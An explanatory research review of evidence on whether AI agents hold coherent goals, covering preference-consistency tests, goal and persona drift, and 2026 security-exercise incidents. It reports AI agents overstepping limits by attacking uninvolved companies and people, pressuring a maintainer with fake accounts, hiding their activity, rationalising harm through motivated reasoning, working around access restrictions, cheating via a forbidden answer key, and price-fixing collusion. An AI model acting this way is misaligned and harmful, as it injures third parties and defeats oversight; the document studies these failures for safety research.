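A better rung should never win less often than a worse one against the same statement. Win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%, from the worst rung to the best, pass this test, but if the fifth figure falls to 45%, the sequence fails. The simplest violation is a cycle, in which the model prefers a severe recession to losing a friend's trust, and a mild recession to a severe one, but prefers losing the friend's trust to the mild recession.

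When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Yet only 59.5% of the seven-rung sequences were free of reversals. The scores ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through pre-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. For six models, the team measured the share of sequences without a reversal both with and without reasoning:

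| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every size of GPT-5.4, but it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid less consistent. Size had no clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues speculate that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, might make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

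The test is very strict because one backward step fails a whole six-step sequence. A model that goes backwards on only 8% of steps, independently of one another, will fail about 40% of sequences. A reversal can also be consistent with a single ranking. If one rung beats a statement 90% of the time and the next beats it 85%, the model still usually prefers both rungs to the statement.

In another respect the test is too lenient, because a model passes if it rejects every rung in favour of the outside statement. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best scores but also unusually flat win rates. In a separate statistical test, Opus 4.6 with reasoning reliably shifted its choices as the rungs improved in 58% of sequences, the lowest figure of any configuration, against an average of 77%. Reasoning also lowered this figure for all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore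 come from models settling on one answer for a whole ladder.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly measure different things. Random triples usually contain outcomes that are far apart, such as a pet parrot and a war, which are easy to rank consistently. Neighbouring rungs in the ladder test are close together, so small inconsistencies show up. Mazeika and colleagues also measure how well one ranking fits overall, and scattered errors barely affect that fit. In the ladder test, a single reversal is enough for a whole sequence to fail.

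A Thurstonian model can itself produce reversals. Suppose one rung has a mean utility of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the next rung up has a mean of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 2. Against a statement with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lower rung is chosen 76% of the time and the higher rung only 70%. A utility function can therefore fit an AI model's choices well even though the AI model fails many ladders.

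The studies disagree about the effect of scale. Mazeika and colleagues compared models across a very wide range of ability, while the clearest size comparison in *Incoherent Values?* involves three versions of GPT-5.4, all of them quite capable. Greater capability may remove gross contradictions early on and then stop helping much, which would fit both results. If so, further scaling alone won't remove the smaller inconsistencies.

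### Do models use their abilities towards a goal?

A system can rank outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring them about. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

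To estimate what each model could achieve using its full ability, the researchers tested it on the parts of a task separately, then simulated its result on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in isolation. In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a small set to build the tallest possible tower. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly inaccurate. If random choices give a 15 cm tower, full ability gives 18 cm and the model builds one of 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3. Because the score is relative to each model's own ability, a weak model can get a perfect score by doing its best.

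Most models fell short of that. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models came out in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a general trait of a model. But the tests used at most five blocks and covered only non-reasoning models from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents.

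An agent might miss its goal because it makes little effort or because it misunderstands its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tried to distinguish these causes by examining a model's internal states. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, text maps of mazes from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model could see the whole maze and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

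Its behaviour looked fairly goal-directed. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the assigned goal.

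The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The probes got around 70% of squares right and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map decoded by the probes. Of its moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right on that map. Many of its mistakes may therefore have come from an imprecise internal map of the maze rather than from failing to pursue the goal.

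That conclusion is tentative, because the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better overall than they fitted the decoded map. Copying altered activations into the model changed its moves only when the researchers did so in every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the model relies on the decoded map. The model's plans were also hard to read more than a few moves ahead. A probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing, but the best probe got the next five moves right only 7.3% of the time.

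*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, found that models in grid worlds often represent information about the task more reliably than they act on it. So some failures happen even though the model has the information it needs.

### Holding a goal under pressure

Long projects also expose an agent to distractions and competing demands. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The agent received news articles and emails from colleagues that favored higher profits, but none included an instruction to change its goal. All four models drifted from the goal to some degree. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens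 (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) reran the simulation for 30 steps with the goal of maximizing profit. Only the older GPT-4o-mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations.

The team then had newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, with a record in their context of how its trades had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, even though both had kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all variations of this test. In another experiment, the team rewrote the goal in an agent's instructions partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, whereas Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to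 the new one.

The simulations were short, with about ten runs per condition, but Menon and colleagues show that a record left by another agent can override the goal in an agent's instructions. This is a serious weakness for long projects that rely on such records.

### Persona drift

Developers train chat models to present a particular character, or *persona*, usually a helpful assistant. Persona drift is a shift away from that persona during an interaction. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

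Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift inside three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 characters and compared its activations across them. The activations varied mainly along a line from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers, with the default assistant near the professional end. The team could then track a model's position on this line during a conversation.

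Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to that persona. They conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to it.

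Coding agents work in much longer sessions. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, the longest of which had 2,484 user messages. At various points they copied the session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. They compared the answer with one the same model gave after an equal amount of filler text. A model might say it has no preferences after the filler, but answer "Python" after hours of real coding.

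Another model scored each answer from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (fully in the assistant persona). In the main comparison, which used one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.30 points. The shift usually appeared early and didn't grow as the session went on. Summarizing the conversation to save space, as Codex does, didn't reliably undo the shift.

The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average shift over all 57 sessions was only 0.165 points by the main judge's scores, and judges from five model families disagreed about whether the shift was towards or away from the persona. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect to the agent's own history. The models still identified themselves as AI assistants, so the change was mainly in their tone and the preferences they expressed. Ding and colleagues didn't find that the agents had begun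 pursuing different objectives.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson et al., 2026) concludes from this research that current models don't yet maintain stable personas over long interactions. That may no longer be true of every model. In tests that Ding and colleagues added in September 2026, GPT-6's tone barely shifted. But newer models aren't always steadier. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, the largest change they reported, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell between the two.

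### From survey answers to actions

Much of the evidence for consistent preferences comes from questions whose answers have no consequences for the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) classes *Utility Engineering* as one of these studies of *stated preferences*, and notes that people's stated preferences often differ from their behaviour. Researchers can instead study *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what a system does.

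Models' stated preferences can depend on how researchers ask about them. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent consistency of models' values depended strongly on the method of questioning. In *ContextEcho*, the same question about programming languages got different answers depending on the text before it. A forced choice also makes a model rank outcomes that it might otherwise leave unranked.

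Even when a model states its preferences consistently, they may have little influence on what it does. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten leading models a standard questionnaire about values and a set of practical scenarios. The models agreed closely with one another, but the values each one endorsed in the questionnaire only weakly matched those it acted on in the scenarios. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* also reports a gap between utility and behaviour, in the same models whose choices a utility function had predicted well. The gap makes some sense because training rewards a model for doing whatever task it is given, which does little to teach it to work harder for results it ranked highly in a survey.

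Models show some regular preferences when their choices have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models from ten providers chose between tasks and then had to do the ones they chose. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks, and they chose the short version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. But choosing between tasks is much easier than pursuing an outcome through months of work.

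Of the three tests of a coherent agentic system, current models come closest to passing the one for consistent preferences, at least in the preferences they state. These contain few major contradictions, and people make small slips too, so models may be able to meet a professional standard. But nobody has shown that models act on the same preferences when doing so means giving something up.

In simulated tasks, the best models can keep an assigned goal under pressure for dozens of steps, but a misleading history can still divert many of them. These simulations are far too short to show whether an agent could keep its goal for weeks.

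The evidence is weakest for coherence across tasks. Models differ consistently in how much effort they apply, and many change their manner depending on the conversation, but neither finding shows whether a model pursues the same objectives in unrelated tasks. To find out, researchers would need to follow many copies of one model through long and varied work. Agents' actions on real computer systems are more direct evidence of consistent objectives than any questionnaire.

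## What did the 2026 incidents show about how AI agents pursue goals?

In 2026, AI agents in security exercises attacked real companies and people who were not involved. Some agents worked for more than a day without human input, so the records show how models pursue a goal for much longer than in a 30-step simulation of an investment fund.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases involving its Claude models in capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, an agent has to find a hidden piece of data (the flag) on a practice network. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's products.

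Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and spent most of the session trying to publish malicious software in a public repository. It eventually succeeded and used the software to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost its assigned target when the practice machine shut down on schedule, so it looked elsewhere and broke into another organization's system. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded and changed user records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. The command to quit didn't work, and the model went on to break into a third party's machine, though it tried to give up seven more times along the way.

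The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July 2026 during an exercise in which it deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the maintainer refused and that no real-world harm resulted.

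### Explaining away the evidence

In July, Anthropic had described its cases as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It changed its view after testing that reasoning. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classed 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

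The research model was more careful but made the same kind of error. It used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real, and classed 31% of its evidence as signs of a real system. A separate copy of the model classed 66% of the same evidence that way when shown each item on its own.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), a technical report from AISI, lists 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One circular argument was that no proper exercise would require an attack on an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Every invalid argument the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would allow the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack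 of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

### Replaying the decisions

Both organizations tested what would have stopped the agents by restarting the model from points in the records after changing what it could see. Other software simulated the responses to the model's actions, so the replays did not affect any real system.

Järviniemi and colleagues started from a summary of Mythos 5's conversation up to just before it submitted the malicious code, and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. They let the model continue its work for up to 50 turns in some replays, and in others asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

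With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued its work, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 clarifications. Adding a section that explicitly said not to attack reduced this to three replays. Five of the other six models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked.

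Anthropic got a similar result when it replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious software. Evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

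The unambiguous statement may have worked better than AISI's clarifications because of where it appeared. Anthropic also tried inserting a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity came after the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". The clarifications in AISI's replays were part of a long summary, and their effect could have weakened over the up to 50 turns that followed.

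### How newer models behaved

AISI and Anthropic also built simulated exercises in which models started fresh and were tempted to attack outsiders. AISI measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while Anthropic counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity or deceiving a person.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver an attack | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
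|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | – |

Anthropic's figures are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action and its automated tester tried to provoke them. In both sets, the Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. But they also suspected far more often that their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of AISI's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that don't look like tests.

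OpenAI's models attacked more often with each release. GPT-6 Astra's behavior is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it correctly said that the results it was getting were fabricated. When models held back, newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable agent with the same priorities would overcome those obstacles more often.

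### Persistence without consistency

These agents appear strongly coherent within a task. Mythos 5 kept looking for the same flag despite repeated failures, even after a summary had twice replaced its conversation, and it was still trying when its session timed out.

But an assignment has limits as well as an aim. If a locksmith hired to open one flat also opens the neighbours' doors, she hasn't kept to the job, however hard she works. The fading reminders suggest that the agents kept to their current plan better than to the whole assignment. Judged by the standard of a competent professional, they showed only part of coherence within a task.

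The gap between what the models did and what they said is harder to interpret. An agent that ranks finishing its task above avoiding harm would do things it calls harmful, and its preferences would be consistent, though alarming. The gap also depends on how the question is worded. When AISI asked only whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

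The research model's answers in Anthropic's assessment are harder to reconcile with its actions. When researchers asked whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 replies. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. So it claimed to put avoiding harm first, but it adopted the belief that the target was simulated, and that priority therefore rarely stopped it.

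This is a problem for anyone testing whether a system has consistent preferences, because choices reveal how an agent ranks outcomes only if the tester knows what the agent believes about them. An agent that doesn't mind hurting strangers will make the same choices as one that concludes no strangers are involved because that belief suits its goal.

### Confusion, task completion or goals of its own?

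The simplest explanation is that the models were confused. Their instructions said they were in a simulation, and many of their training tasks were simulated. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI's researchers as saying they were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

If confusion alone caused the behaviour, correcting the mistake should change it. Correction worked fairly well for Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. For Mythos 5, correcting the mistake often changed its statements but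 not its actions, so confusion explains its behaviour poorly.

A second explanation is that training had pushed the models too hard towards finishing tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, though they describe their evidence as indirect. Anthropic has some evidence that different training changes this behaviour. Some training tasks reward a model for accepting that a job is impossible, and Anthropic had dropped a set of these from Mythos 5's training. A version trained with a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But biased reasoning didn't become more common during Mythos 5's training, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

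The third possibility is that the models had goals of their own. Some of Mythos 5's conduct would fit this. Scientific American reported that when the agent was challenged in the AISI incident, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. In Anthropic's replays, it admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

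However, deception can also serve an assigned task. An agent with a separate goal should pursue it even when the task is gone. Anthropic gave the research model a way to end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit without such an offer. In its four cases, Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight.

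Over-trained task completion fits the records best, though confusion about permission also contributed in Opus 4.7's case. The test with the exit doesn't rule out score-seeking, because a model that mainly pursued a good score would also accept an exit that carried no penalty. Researchers could add a small penalty for quitting and see whether the model still took the exit. To look for other goals, they could give copies of one model many unrelated assignments, with money and computing power within reach, and check whether the unrequested actions served a common goal. If copies kept acquiring computing power whether they were fixing a website or planning a conference, that would be much better evidence of a goal of their own than one agent's continued pursuit of a flag.

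### Workarounds in other kinds of work

According to the September assessment, the misbehaviour in the four incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described similar but milder misbehaviour. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, worked around restrictions on access to data, and evaded the limits of one of its own tools. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and considers them significantly less severe than the security incidents.

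The October cases and Anthropic's simulations of ordinary software and data work both make it less likely that the agents attacked only because they had been told to hack something. In the simulations, the model could not complete its task without probing or breaking the boundary of its permitted environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

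The agents tended to get around obstacles in hacking exercises, form-filling and data engineering. That is a shared method, but coherence across tasks requires shared objectives. Opus 4.7 also attacked the same company in four separate runs, but all four copies had the same assignment and made the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show what they would have had in common on different tasks.

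## Which training and commercial practices make systems more coherent?

A company could build a coherent agentic system without intending to. Developers adopt several ordinary practices to make their products more useful, and each moves a system closer to passing at least one of the three tests.

### How it could happen without anyone aiming at it

Developers already use reinforcement learning on tasks with hundreds of steps, and training on longer tasks more strongly favours models that keep track of their objective. Suppose one version of a model loses track of its objective about once in 100 steps, another about once in 1,000, and neither recovers. They would succeed 90% and 99% of the time on a ten-step task, but 0.7% and 61% of the time on a 500-step task. Training on longer tasks also favours models that notice when they have gone off course and recover.

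This selects for coherence within a task. But a model works through many tasks in training, and some habits help in nearly all of them, such as keeping notes, getting around obstacles and working out how a grader will score the result. Training reinforces those habits each time they help, and they could grow into an objective that the model carries from one task to the next. The most likely objective is finishing the task or getting a good score, because the tasks have that in common.

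Memory lets an agent's priorities outlast a conversation. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) describes how Asana, which makes software for managing work, runs Claude agents as teammates with limited roles and shared memory. If a manager tells such an agent that accessibility matters more than launch dates, and the agent applies that priority to every later project, it has become more coherent across tasks without retraining. But the same model will have different notes at another company, so memory tends to produce many coherent agents with different priorities rather than one coherent model.

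Developers also train for consistency directly. In one method, they record a model's answer to a plain question, then train it to give the same answer when the question includes an irrelevant cue, such as a remark that the user favours option B. Character training teaches a model to show the same personality in many kinds of conversation. Both methods make a product more predictable and push it towards coherence across tasks. Neither guarantees good traits, and Jhaveri and colleagues cite evidence that consistency training can also reinforce harmful ones.

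Customers also give companies a commercial reason to make agents more coherent. An agent that works through the night can save a day's labour, far more than one that needs checking every twenty minutes. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about the software company Cognition, says that Cognition was founded on the bet that agents should run for hours at a time, although models weren't good enough in its first year. Cognition's agent, Devin, can now watch a company's chat channel and take on a problem without being asked. Cognition's Silas Alberti expects that within a year or two, 90% of agent sessions will start with the agent finding a problem itself. Unlike an agent that waits for instructions, one that chooses its own work needs some standing view of which problems matter.

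Sales of agents have grown very fast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue (a month's revenue times 12) in early February 2026, nine months after its release. *Multi-Agent Systems and Orchestration* (Trent, 2026) cites data from more than 20,000 customers of the software company Databricks, whose use of multi-agent workflows rose by 327% in four months, though perhaps from a small base. Both figures suggest that a company can earn a great deal from agents that need less supervision, though neither measures coherence.

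### How strong is the evidence for these pressures?

Jhaveri and colleagues argue that coherence improves with scale and explicit training, and that long tasks and work in teams of agents add pressure toward coherence. Their sources support some of these claims better than others.

The argument about scale is based on the study by Mazeika and colleagues, but the later ladder tests found no clear effect of model size on coherence among recent models.

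The sources cited on long tasks show that tasks are getting longer and that current models' personas drift. It is reasonable to infer that training on long tasks makes a model's objectives steadier, but the sources don't show that this has happened in any model.

Their own experiment is more direct evidence about how a model responds to setbacks. They rejected answers from Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, up to seven times, then gave it a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% after seven neutral replies. Several kinds of extra training reduced misbehaviour, even when the trained model continued the same conversation as the original model.

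However, only two of the methods reduced the *additional* misbehaviour that followed rejection: training the model to have a joyful character, and training it on documents that presented failure in a better light. Both made the model worse at correcting errors. The joyful version caught 24.5% of planted mistakes, down from 40.5%. The experiment covered one fairly small model, and each of these two methods was tried only once, but it suggests that training for a steadier temperament can reduce competence, and a coherent agentic system needs both.

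The claim about teams, that an agent must behave predictably enough for other agents to plan around it, has no source. Teams certainly suffer when their members behave unpredictably. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica, 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in teams of older models, including a group caused by agents working at cross purposes. But such failures make a model more coherent only if developers train on them. Developers can instead build software that keeps the team organized, without changing the model.

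### Two proofs by teams of agents

Two mathematical projects in 2026 show how much a team can do with that software. Both translated existing proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents produced a complete computer-checked version in 11 days in August 2026, proving about 30,000 theorems along the way. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, provided the mathematical guidance in occasional messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

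The agents' first attempts had failed. They made early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Peng's group at Columbia University. The platform stores the full plan as a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on, so no agent has to remember the plan. An agent can split a hard statement into parts or look up which unproved parts are ready to work on. Once agents have proved every part, the platform marks the whole statement as proved.

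The agents also corrected each other. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, says that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last evening, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The second agent rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction.

Axiom Math, an AI company, took on an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The agents started from a blueprint with 108 milestones. *The Classification of Finite Simple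 Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the blueprint and lists 31 human contributors. The team found 34 notable problems in the published record and had to take a different route through part of the proof because of the most serious one.

### Was the coherence in the model, the software or the people?

Removing a component can show whether a system's coherence depends on it. Claude's attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem failed without Prove2Me, so at that stage the model couldn't keep the project coherent by itself.

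Anthropic later repeated the work without Prove2Me or the researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model. They had general tools, including a shared database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. The team reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens, and the new proof was one-seventh as long. By Claude's own assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements in the original proof's files repeated a statement in another file word for word.

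Anthropic still supplied the plan. It gave the agents 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem. It also gave them a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. One agent led 999 helpers, and the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each encouraging it to keep going. The newer model needed less specialized software and no live direction, but whether it could have devised such a plan and kept to it is still unknown.

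A separate project on part of the classification also relied on an external record. The Chinese newspaper report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes a system built by a team led from Tsinghua University. Its longest run lasted just over nine days, and it compressed its working information hundreds of times in that period. A "proof map" of sub-goals and failed approaches kept the work connected, and the system paused to consult people about doubtful points.

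In all these projects, people chose the objective, the software preserved the plan, and the models did the proofs and much of the checking. Lean also helped by rejecting faulty steps immediately, which kept many errors from building up. A manager running a long business project has nothing comparable. The projects are therefore good evidence that teams of agents can pursue a goal for weeks when a person has set it and a computer can check the work. They are much weaker evidence that a model would keep its objectives without those supports.

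### Could a team be the first coherent system?

The professional standard allows a system whatever notes and software it needs, so a team of agents with a shared database could count as a single system. But if people have to keep setting the team's priorities, the coherent system includes those people as well as the agents, and industry has not yet produced a coherent AI.

The case that teamwork makes models more coherent is strongest for coherence within a task. Teams can also do a lot of work quickly. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) interviewed the OpenAI researcher about a team of 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. The agents used 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million each. A team can therefore stay coherent through a much longer project than any member could manage alone. This weakens the argument that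 teamwork pushes models towards coherence, because dividing the work reduces how long each agent must stay coherent. Brown noted that a team is less efficient than a single agent because no member has all the context, and that there isn't yet very good science on teams of this size.

Teams of agents can also organize their own work to some extent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents shared a forum and searched 15 software projects for security flaws. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) recounts that the agents chose where to look and gradually developed tools and specialities. They found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million. Much of the difference came from searching more code. Within the same directories, both approaches used about the same number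 of tokens per flaw.

Consistent preferences are harder for a team, because a group can contradict itself even if none of its members does. Suppose three agents vote on the purchasing agent's three contracts:

| Agent | Ranks first | Ranks second | Ranks third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheapest | Fastest | Highest-quality |
| 2 | Fastest | Highest-quality | Cheapest |
| 3 | Highest-quality | Cheapest | Fastest |

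Each agent's ranking is consistent, but a majority of the team prefers the cheapest option to the fastest, the fastest to the highest-quality, and the highest-quality to the cheapest. A money pump could exploit this cycle. A lead agent with the final say would avoid the cycle if its own preferences were consistent.

Experiments with groups of agents that serve several people point in a similar direction. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday tasks in which users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group got worse results when each user had a separate agent than when everybody shared one. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some stalled as teams grew. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget.

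The most plausible candidate is therefore a team with one assignment, a clear hierarchy and a lasting record of its decisions. The proof teams had all of these, but each worked on a single project, so their results don't show whether such a team would be coherent across tasks. A better test would be to keep one team together for a year, give it unrelated projects and see whether it brought the same priorities to each.

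### What pushes the other way

Most training gives the model a new goal with every task and scores each attempt separately. A model that sacrificed its current task to help with another would usually lose points, so this training discourages objectives that span several tasks, unless they help with every one. Customers likewise each give the model a new assignment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* makes this a deliberate policy by banning other objectives.

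The lack of shared memory between copies is also an obstacle to a shared long-term project, but copies may not need it to act alike, because they have the same training. According to 冷眸, Anthropic's experiments found that agents built on one model tended to make similar decisions, and that competing agents could come to fix prices by watching public signals, without communicating directly. Those agents had similar assignments, though, so their behaviour doesn't show what copies with different assignments would have in common.

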